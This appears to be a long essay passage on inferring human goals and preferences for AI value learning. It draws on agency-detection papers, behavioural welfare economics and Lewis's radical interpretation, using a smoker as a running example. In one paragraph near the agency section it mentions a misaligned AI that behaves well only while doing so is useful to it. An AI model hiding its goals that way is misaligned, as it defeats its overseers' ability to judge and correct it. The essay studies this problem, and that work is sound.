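The standard is least useful where people can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. Suppose an AI writes investment plans so complicated that people accept or reject them more or less at random. No preference between the plans helps to predict these choices, so by definition people have no competent preference that a bad plan could violate. Steiner says it still feels as if something has gone wrong. One could answer that people do have a competent preference for keeping their savings, and that a ruinous plan violates it. That answer works when people eventually recognise the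 consequences as bad. It would not help with an AI that produced persuasive arguments about how to live, because the people it persuaded might never regard the result as a loss. *Goodhart: Endgame* accepts that it is hard to use one-sided competent preferences to capture what we think of as bad behaviour in supervised learning, in which people label examples because they can't write down their rules.

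### Tests for whether something is an agent

Several researchers have tried to define mathematically when it is useful to describe a system as an agent. A good definition would make Steiner's set of agent-shaped models less mysterious.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". An *agent* has a goal and, apart from occasional mistakes, takes one of the best actions for it. An observer starts by giving each description a probability of one half, averages over many possible devices and goals, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

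They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They also strongly favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, so the method does not require perfect rationality.

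In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. An observer who allows for agents that change goals will conclude that the triangle is almost certainly an agent. If the observer assumes that each agent keeps one goal throughout, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one. The observer also chooses the list of possible goals, the range of devices and the prior weights. With one natural way of penalising slow programs, everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalising complicated goals twice as heavily. They regard any such verdict as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

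A device description of the smoker might be that she lights up whenever she sees a packet. If this predicted her smoking better than any goal did, this test would classify that part of her behaviour as having no goal. But few people would conclude that she doesn't care whether she smokes.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

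The test uses experiments to identify decisions. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. On a quarter of its attempts, it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse changes how it chooses, its movement is a decision. To find out what the mouse values as an end in itself, the experimenter can make getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

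This test also depends on what the modeller counts as the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the thing an agent values, the procedure will label whatever leads to that thing as what the agent values. Suppose the smoker wants the calm she gets from a cigarette because it helps her be patient with her children. If the model includes the calm but not the patience, the test could wrongly classify calm as something she wants for its own sake.

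The model's level of detail also matters. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to an actor-critic system, an arrangement that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. In a detailed model, the actor and the critic are two agents with different goals, while a coarser model of the same system has only one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

They prove that their procedure finds the correct agents and goals under certain assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, including the new ones that the experiments create. People who give in to temptation violate this assumption, and the competing models of the smoker disagree about whether she is one of them. Experiments of this kind provide better evidence than a record of past choices, since they can expose rules such as the one about the nearer plate, but they still require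 an assumption about error.

### Measuring how far a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also criticise this approach. Kenton's procedure finds an agent only when the model includes certain special variables, but a modeller can often write the same causal structure with or without them. MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They measure how goal-directed a system is towards a utility function by how well one can predict its behaviour from the assumption that it is optimising that function.

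To calculate this for a single choice, they assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour and find the value of β that predicts best. The measure is the average of log π(a) − log(1/n), where π(a) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the action taken and n is the number of available actions. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, and one that always does scores 0.69, or one bit. The woman with the bananas scores 0.53 bits per choice, or 53 bits over 100 days. The measure is therefore Steiner's score without the subtraction for complexity.

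Without such a penalty, the greedy pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would get a perfect score for any system that never acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the modeller choose which variables a goal may concern, excluding the system's own actions. The score depends heavily on this choice, so a system that pursues something the modeller did not think to measure may appear to have hardly any goal.

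Their measure also ignores the direction of a preference. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, because the formula allows β to be negative. They mention the option of making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This would remove the flipped models, but it assumes that nobody reliably does worse than chance at getting what she wants.

In one of their experiments, a different utility function predicted a simulated agent's behaviour better than the reward function the researchers had given it. They computed the agent's best policy for reaching a goal region on a grid while avoiding a cliff. When the region was four squares long, the true reward function scored 18.9 for prediction, while an algorithm searching for a utility function that predicted well found one that scored 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares,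 so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. This is a toy example, and the two functions recommend much the same behaviour on that grid. But if someone blocked the nearest squares, an assistant relying on the better predictor would have no information that the others were just as good.

The measure also covers only the situations a system gets into. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first steps differ and lead to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's might distinguish real goals from ones that happen to fit familiar situations.

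### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods can measure an objective property. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They stress the problem of how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and behaviour in the original grid will not show whether the condition belongs there. A nicotine patch would satisfy the smoker if she wants nicotine, but not if she wants an excuse to stand outside with her friends.

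Further experiments could separate many such goals, for example by giving her a patch and seeing whether she still goes outside. The difficulty Rajcic and Søgaard describe is therefore partly practical. It is more serious when an AI must act in situations that nobody has tried, because the goals that remain indistinguishable may call for different actions there.

They also describe a way to separate what a system wants from what it can do. Researchers first measure its abilities in controlled tests, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This might supply the human limits that Steiner's models need, since a person who can't find a cure for cancer would no longer seem to want cancer. But a test reveals someone's ability only if she is trying to do well in it, so researchers must first assume something about her goals.

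Looking for goals inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, partly because different weights can produce the same behaviour. This is weak evidence about people, since the networks were very simple and the classifier saw only their weights, not their activity during the task.

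Newer work has nonetheless moved towards combining evidence from behaviour with evidence about internal mechanisms. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency, and calls for attention to the mechanisms that produce behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of AI systems, and warns that a system with the wrong goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it. This is a problem for any purely predictive standard, since a model that attributes the right goals to the system and one that attributes the wrong goals may predict its behaviour equally well until it has a reason to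 stop behaving well.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists precise definitions of *goal* and *belief* among the things mathematicians might contribute. Until such definitions exist, anyone who uses Steiner's score has to decide which models count as agent-shaped before comparing how well they predict.

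## How welfare economists separate preferences from mistakes

Economists who advise governments also have to use people's conflicting choices to work out what they want. Welfare economics, which judges whether policies make people better off, traditionally assumes that whatever a person chooses is better for her than what she turns down. This works only if she chooses consistently. In one experiment, researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug first and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either a mug or the same sums of money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, remark that owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as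 highly. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned well, and they count her as better off when she gets it. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, among its most influential advocates, imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The manager has to put something at the front, and Sunstein and Thaler want her to choose a display that makes customers better off by their own judgement. She can't infer that judgement from their purchases, because those change with the display. Sunstein and Thaler therefore appeal to what customers would choose with full attention,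 complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

According to Infante and colleagues, this approach treats a person as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before the person acts. No economist believes this literally, but purification works only if people can form preferences that don't depend on context. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no general reason to think people can do this.

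"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" uses the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but he also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not determine which is better for him overall, since nobody has shown that there is a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If they don't, he can follow a slight inclination towards whatever is at the front without breaking any principle of reasoning. If rational agents had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gaps arbitrarily, and it would be strange to treat his arbitrary choice of fruit as what Joe had preferred all along.

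Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often contrast with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later and may mostly assist the automatic kind, so it won't necessarily be able to produce consistent preferences by itself. They do accept purification in some cases, such as when several companies sell the same energy and a customer fails to pick the cheapest tariff. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because prices rank the tariffs objectively, whereas there is no objective ranking of cake and fruit.

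### Whether regret can identify a mistake

Hausman replied that one can infer a purified preference without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman took this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and concluded that he would be better off eating fruit.

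Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) with a fuller description of Joe, who also values small pleasures and thinks that life should have some spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Anyone who counts only the first regret assumes that Joe weighs things correctly in front of the mirror and wrongly in the cafeteria. The same goes for the smoker. So far she has only had regrets in the morning, but on an evening when she had run out of cigarettes, she might have regretted not being able to smoke.

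Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that economists can recognise an unbiased presentation. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one when they see both together but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. The two methods give opposite answers, and neither is obviously biased.

By 2022 Hausman had moved much closer to his critics. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman 2022) describes Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her. Hausman now thinks that economists who "purify" such a choice are inventing a preference ordering, because people largely construct their preferences when they choose. He contrasts Mary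 with Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Correcting Gertrude's belief is enough to show that her choice was a mistake by her own preferences. Hausman still wants cafeterias to display healthy food prominently, but he justifies this with rules of thumb about what is good for most people. A similar rule could justify hiding the smoker's cigarettes without settling whether she wants them hidden.

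A defender of purification could also define purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her present ones. This definition needs no inner agent, but it often gives no unique answer. If a student values a mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser, lowering the first value to match the second would make her consistent, but so would raising the second to match the first, and both changes are equally large.

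### Keeping only the choices that agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge a person's welfare without deciding what she really wants. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices can guide policy simply because she made them, whether or not they reveal what she really wants. When her choices conflict, they use only the comparisons where she never contradicts herself.

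They describe each choice by a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the *frame*, which they call an ancillary condition. A frame is a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but that the policymaker regards as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the time at which she chooses, the order of the options or which option is the default. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. She *unambiguously chooses* x over y, written x P* y, if y is never in C(X, d) when both x and y are available.

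Suppose the smoker can have a cigarette, a piece of nicotine gum or nothing. In each frame, she picks the available option she ranks highest there. The table adds frames one at a time, and its last column lists the comparisons that hold in every frame added so far.

| Frame added | Her ranking in that frame, best first | Unambiguous choices so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, with a packet on the table | Cigarette, gum, nothing | Cigarette over gum, cigarette over nothing, gum over nothing |
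| Evening, with the packet in a drawer | Gum, cigarette, nothing | Cigarette over nothing, gum over nothing |
| Morning, when she decides for the evening | Gum, nothing, cigarette | Gum over nothing |
| Morning, on a form with "nothing" already ticked | Nothing, gum, cigarette | None |

After two frames, a policymaker can conclude that the smoker is worse off with nothing than with the cigarette or the gum, but can't rank those two against each other. After four frames, the policymaker can't rank any pair. An extra frame can only remove comparisons, because a single contrary choice makes a pair ambiguous.

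A partial ranking of this kind can still guide policy because it never forms a circle. Suppose the smoker unambiguously chose a cigarette over gum, gum over nothing, and nothing over a cigarette. If offered all three, she couldn't choose any of them, because she never chooses an option when the one ranked above it is available. But she has to end up with one of them, so no such circle can exist. This argument requires the policymaker to know, or be able to predict, what she would choose from all three. If he knows only her choices from pairs, he may well find a circle.

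Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can make more comparisons without overruling one of her choices. If a criterion ranks x above y when P* does not, she must have been willing to choose y in some situation where x was available. The criterion would then rank that choice below x.

### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel let an economist discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described aloud, and the other when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark when he read it, or a brain scan shows damage to his visual system, the first choice is the better guide. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't mean that they want to be hit by a car. On this account, a mistake is a choice that a person makes while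 misunderstanding her options and that contradicts her choices in other conditions.

Discarding some choices can make options comparable again. If an economist ignores the choice the smoker makes with the packet on the table, the smoker unambiguously chooses gum over a cigarette in the other three frames. Bernheim and Rangel could defend this with their earlier work on addiction. They argued that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to predict rewards when the user sees things associated with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices the user makes away from such cues, for example when she commits herself in advance.

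But the result depends on which choices the economist discards. If he keeps only the two morning frames, she unambiguously chooses having nothing over having a cigarette, and if he keeps only the two evening frames, the reverse. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute between people who trust decisions made at a distance from temptation and people who think that one can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices alone cannot settle it.

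Bernheim and Rangel's test for suspect choices is narrower than a general assumption that craving is a bias. If the packet makes the smoker expect more pleasure than she gets, an economist could detect this by comparing her predictions with her later reports. But the packet may make her want a cigarette without misleading her about anything, as research on "wanting" and liking suggests. She would then be like Mary with the mousse, and the test would give no reason to discard her choice. Bernheim and Rangel add in a footnote that economists might also consider impairments that stop people from doing what they want. To apply that idea to the smoker, an economist would first have to know what she wants, which requires the kind of normative assumption that their criterion was meant to avoid.

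The criterion also does not protect against a mistake that a person makes in every frame. If the smoker always underestimates the danger of cigarettes, her choices may all agree, and discarding all of them leaves the economist with no choices to work from. For people in this position, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who can process information properly. This requires the economist to judge who counts as similar.

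### Modelling how the frame distorts choice

Other economists assume that a person has a complete set of preferences and model how the frame affects her choices. Infante and colleagues describe a general version by Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein, in which choices result from underlying preferences together with rules of thumb that the frame triggers. If the economist knows the rule, he can infer her preferences from her choices, which can produce a ranking even where those choices conflict.

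For example, the smoker chooses a cigarette over gum when the packet is on the table, but gum over a cigarette when the packet is in the drawer. In one model, seeing the packet could exaggerate the appeal of smoking, so she really prefers gum. In another, hiding the packet could make her forget how much she enjoys smoking, so she really prefers the cigarette. Both models predict the same choices. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't rank the two options, so any ranking an economist obtains comes from his choice of model.

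Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker's proposal for medical decisions, which Infante and colleagues examine, has the same difficulty. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky health outcomes. Her answers conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by adding up the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The doctor fits a model in which the patient may overweight or underweight probabilities and give extra weight to losses. He then removes these departures and uses the corrected preferences to choose for her.

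Infante and colleagues test this idea on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let u be the utility of $500,000, v the utility of $2,500,000, and zero the utility of winning nothing. The first preference implies that u > 0.10v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10v. The second implies that 0.10v > 0.11u, which contradicts the first. The flexible model can explain both preferences because it lets someone care more about the difference between 100% and 99% than about the difference between 11% and 10%.

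Under the doctor's method, this unequal weighting would count as an error. But the people making these choices have just heard the exact probabilities and would presumably repeat them correctly if asked. Choosing as if they had false beliefs isn't evidence that they do. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which of the two preferences to give up. The statistician Leonard Savage, who made both choices himself when he first saw the problem, decided after reflection that the second was wrong. Infante and colleagues see no reason why everyone who reflected on the problem would have to agree with him.

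They would accept the doctor's method if he presented it as *regularisation*, meaning simplifying messy answers to fit his chosen model. An economist studying unemployment does something similar when she assigns one home to a person who has two. Neither has to claim to have found a hidden truth. This is close to Armstrong's view that a value-learning procedure defines a person's values instead of discovering them. The doctor then has to defend the model as a reasonable basis for deciding on the patient's behalf, since he can no longer say it reveals what the patient wanted.

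*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies such approaches by how they get from behaviour to welfare. Some assume that welfare-relevant preferences don't depend on context, while others keep consumer sovereignty, the principle of deferring to consumers' choices. When choices depend on context, economists can't fully accept both. They must either overrule some choices to keep the assumption of context-independent preferences, or defer to consumers and accept conflicting guidance.

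### Learning from people whom the frame does not affect

Framing effects also provide evidence about a population, because a frame rarely changes everyone's choice. When firms enrol employees in a retirement plan by default, more of them participate. But Hausman points out that some employees presumably have settled preferences about retirement saving and ignore the default. An economist could try to use these employees' choices to estimate what the others want.

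As an invented example, suppose 80% of employees are in the plan at a firm that enrols them by default, and 50% are at a comparable firm where they have to sign up. Suppose also that nobody would join only if they had to sign up. Then 50% would join under either default, 20% would stay out under either, and 30% would follow the default. Of the 70% who choose consistently, about 71% (50/70) prefer to join.

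If the employees who follow the default have the same preferences as the rest, about 71% of the workforce prefers to join. But they may well differ, because people who ignore a default may have thought harder about retirement or have more money at stake. Without an assumption about the 30% who follow the default, the economist can say only that between 50% and 80% of employees prefer to join. Even this range assumes that everyone has a preference. Hausman thinks many employees construct one when they see the form, and for them the question of whether they prefer to join may have no answer.

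This method needs less theory than a model of how the default distorts each employee's choice. But it treats consistency as a sign that a choice is correct, even though an employee may refuse to join the savings plan under either default because she wrongly believes that the firm can take her savings. It also doesn't identify which of the employees who follow the default would prefer to save. Similarly, knowing that most smokers who ignore the packet on the table choose gum would be little help in working out what one particular smoker prefers.

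### How much of the ranking survives

Even Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires the economist to decide what belongs to the frame and what belongs to the option. If every detail of a situation were part of the option, "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" would be different foods, and Joe's choices would never conflict. But no option would then appear in more than one situation, so economists could infer almost nothing about new choices from past ones. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. If a policymaker chooses a red car for a buyer, the car is still red, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which the buyer would have decided is a feature of her act of choosing, so it belongs to the frame.

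In an experiment that illustrates this distinction, workers chose a snack to receive a week later, and the researchers varied the time of day of both the choice and the delivery. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Hunger at delivery is part of the option because it affects how much someone enjoys the snack, whereas hunger at the time of choice, a week earlier, is part of the frame.

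The smoker's evening craving is harder to classify, because she chooses and smokes at the same moment. Craving may change what the cigarette is like for her, as hunger changes a meal, and it may also change how she decides. If economists treat the craving as part of the option, her choice to smoke in the evening doesn't contradict a choice in the morning not to smoke on an evening without craving, but if they treat it as part of the frame, the two choices conflict. They therefore still have to decide whether her craving is a desire or a bias before they can compare any options.

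Some comparisons hold wherever one draws this line. The smoker presumably never chooses a poisoned cigarette over an ordinary one when she knows which is which. If one student had both of the median valuations in the mug experiment, she would unambiguously choose the mug over $2 and $8 over the mug, but the criterion would not rank the mug against any amount between $3.12 and $7.12. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion leaves less unranked as a person's choices become more consistent, and that it approaches the ordinary ranking when the inconsistencies are small. So little is lost by doing without a privileged model when frames hardly matter, but much is lost for the smoker, whose four frames left no ranking at all of the cigarette, the gum and nothing.

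## Whether rules of charitable interpretation select one model

Economists can't tell from the smoker's choices whether her craving is a desire or a bias, but choices are only a small part of the evidence about her. Long before research on value learning began, philosophers of mind asked whether all the physical facts about a person, including everything in her brain, determine what she believes and wants. They usually imagine an interpreter who knows those facts and must use general rules to infer the person's beliefs and desires. If the rules selected only one model of the human, and didn't simply express the interpreter's own values, that model would be privileged.

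### Translating a stranger

In W. V. Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits too, because nobody ever sees one without the other. The linguist could point and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but he would first have to translate the word for "same", and an odd translation of that word can make up for an odd translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, with no fact to make either one correct. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states that there can never be a uniquely correct way of determining what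 people mean or what they believe.

This view still allows a great many models of the human, though some of the differences between them are harmless. For example, someone who wants a rabbit and someone who wants a complete set of undetached rabbit parts will both be content with a rabbit.

Donald Davidson accepted Quine's thesis and extended it from translating sentences to interpreting people. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) points out that an interpreter who starts from scratch can't have detailed information about the speaker's beliefs, and so must work out beliefs and meanings together. If a stranger calls a passing hare a "rabbit", he may have mistaken the animal, or he may use the word for hares too. Similarly, we can explain the same action by different goals if we assume different errors.

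Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right and looks for a theory on which the stranger is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Davidson added that the interpreter judges this by his own standards, so the principle is openly a norm that the interpreter brings. If he thinks that health matters more than a cigarette, he will see the smoker as loving the good but sometimes slipping. If he enjoys a cigarette himself after a bad day, he may find nothing in her smoking to excuse. Each interpreter might end up with a single model, but the two models would differ.

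McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denied that we need charity to ascribe beliefs. If interpretation guaranteed that people are mostly right, he argued, the sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world could not arise, and it plainly does. One could argue similarly about desires. We can seriously wonder whether a person wants mostly bad things, which would make little sense if having desires meant mostly wanting what is good.

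### Lewis's constraints

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis 1974) gives the fullest statement of the problem. The philosopher David Lewis imagines a man called Karl, about whom we know every physical fact, including the charges of his particles and how he would have moved in other circumstances. We know nothing yet about his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their minds, so if the physical facts leave something open, no further fact could settle it.

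Inferring a person's desires from physical facts requires principles that connect the two. Lewis drew six such principles from the common-sense theory of persons. The last column of the table applies them to the smoker.

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation | What it suggests about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life so far | She wants to stay healthy |
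| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | She wants a cigarette on the evenings when she smokes |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to speak truly in his language and expects others to do the same | When she says that she regrets smoking, she is probably trying to tell the truth |
| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give Karl's sentences their meanings | "Quit" doesn't change its meaning from one morning to the next |
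| Manifestation | Karl can normally put his beliefs into words, unless he has a reason to deceive | If she says that smoking harms her, she believes it |
| Triangle | Karl's attitudes are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | Nothing new, since she speaks our language |

Charity and Rationalization favor different models here. Applied strictly, Rationalization requires every action to have the highest expected utility by the person's own beliefs and desires. The model in which the smoker likes an occasional cigarette meets this standard on all thirty evenings, while the craving model fails it on nine. Lewis asked only that a person conform to the principles more or less, but then someone has to decide how many irrational evenings to accept in order to attribute a sensible desire to the smoker.

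The smoker's words might help select a model. Lewis's Manifestation principle covers beliefs, and he thought there should be a companion principle for desires, though he did not see quite how to state it. Such a principle would support her claim that she wants to quit, unless she had a reason to deceive. But in the model where she is insincere, she has one, because her friends expect her to talk about quitting.

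Lewis also let desires vary in strength and over time. We could therefore have a complete interpretation and still know only that the smoker mostly wants a cigarette at nine in the evening and mostly wants to be healthy at nine in the morning. Someone building an AI to serve the smoker needs to know which desire the AI should act on, which is not part of Lewis's problem.

Lewis distinguished two ways in which more than one interpretation could survive. In the first, no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, and several different compromises are equally good. Lewis found this hard to deny, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. The smoker seems to be a similar case, so even Lewis might have accepted several models of her. In the second, two quite different interpretations both fit perfectly. Lewis refused to believe this could happen, and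 wrote that anyone who proved it to him would have proved that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo. It gives no independent reason to expect a unique answer, since it amounts to a promise to add principles until only one interpretation remains.

On Lewis's account, the principles are partly a matter of fact. They help define "belief" and "desire", so nothing counts as Karl's desires unless it roughly conforms to them, and whether anything in Karl does conform is not up to us. But Charity refers to what Karl *ought* to desire, and Lewis said we have to use our own opinion about that. He answered the complaint that it is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair answer to a single interpreter who is uneasy about relying on her own values, but it doesn't help two interpreters who disagree.

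A more careful version of Charity allows for circumstances. It requires that we and Karl share a set of basic values that would lead to our desires if combined with our beliefs, and to his desires if combined with his beliefs. This requirement is only approximate, because training also changes basic values, and Karl may have learned to like raw eel. For the smoker, the shared values presumably include both health and pleasure. Choosing between the craving model and the model in which she simply likes to smoke would require knowing how much weight she gives to each value, and training may have changed that too.

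Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added a method that might separate errors from goals. He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In normal calculators of this model, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17. A defective calculator can be in that state, and we would still say that the number is in its register, even though the state no longer does what it should. Lewis thought we should likewise choose the scheme of interpretation that works best for Karl's whole kind and apply it to Karl, even if he is an exception. This gives a standard for malfunction that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks Karl should want.

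Whether the smoker's evening urge is a malfunction depends on which kind he belongs to. It might be a malfunction in a human being but normal in a nicotine addict. Lewis conceded that nothing may settle the choice of kind, and that several schemes for assigning attitudes may tie. In that case, he said, we can credit a person only with the attitudes on which the tied schemes agree, much as Bernheim and Rangel keep only the comparisons in which a person never contradicts herself. Or, more daringly, we can credit her with all the attitudes that any of them assigns, in which case the smoker would both want to smoke and want not to.

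### Natural properties

By 1983 Lewis had also found a way to construct perverse interpretations that no amount of behaviour can rule out. The person is perfectly rational in all of them, which is not true of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs.

In this construction, an interpretation lists the probability that a person assigns to each way the world might be and how good she thinks each of these worlds is. Two worlds are *equivalent* for her if everything she ever observes and does is the same in both. Suppose the smoker assigns a probability of 0.99 to a world where distant strangers she will never hear about are thriving, and 0.01 to an equivalent world where they suffer terribly. She scores the first world at 10 and the second at −100, so together they contribute 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 to the expected value of what she does. If we swap both the probabilities and the scores, the smoker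 is almost certain that the strangers suffer and thinks this is good, but the contribution is still 8.9. If an interpreter makes such swaps throughout, every action keeps its expected value, so both interpretations predict the same choices and both make them rational. The difference would matter for an AI that served her, since the AI could affect people she never hears about.

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, calls a version of this the "bubble puzzle". In his example, Karl hits one end of a seesaw to send the banknotes on the other end up to where he can catch them. Karl may believe that the world is normal and want to be rich in it, or he may believe that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him and want to be rich in a world like that. Williams shows that one can turn Lewis's quick sketch into a proof, but only with a particular theory of rational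 choice. The original argument fails on the theory Lewis held, though Williams also looks for ways to generalise it.

Lewis's remedy was *natural properties*, which make things really alike. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Being green is less natural, and being "grue" is even less so, where something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. He held that an interpreter should presume that people think about and want fairly natural things. If a woman tries to stay alive, the interpreter should presume that she wants a long life, and not that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. The presumption can fail, since someone might adopt a strange goal, but that person would have to say or do something that pointed to it.

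This counts against the swapped model of the smoker. Her behaviour shows that she wants the people around her to do well, so on the swapped model she would want them to do well in everything she will ever find out about and badly in everything else. Such a desire is unnatural for the same reason that "grue" is.

Naturalness, if it exists, is a fact about the world, not a preference of the interpreter. It might repair part of the appeal to simplicity, which failed partly because a description's length depends on the language. Lewis held that one property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is shorter and less complex, which amounts to choosing a language based on facts about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* reports Theodore Sider's worry that properties such as greenness and grueness may have only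 infinitely long definitions of this kind, so length could not rank them. Other philosophers doubt that we need natural properties at all. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) develops variants of several of Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, that do without them.

Even if naturalness works as well as Lewis hoped, it rules out only the bizarre models. Liking a cigarette after a bad day and wanting to be healthy are both ordinary desires, and neither has an arbitrary boundary, so the two main models of the smoker would both remain.

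### Two patterns in one person

Daniel Dennett thought that some rivals of this sort might never be eliminated. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts from the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. From this stance, you can predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, which you could never do by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles. Dennett took this success as evidence that talk of beliefs and desires describes a real pattern.

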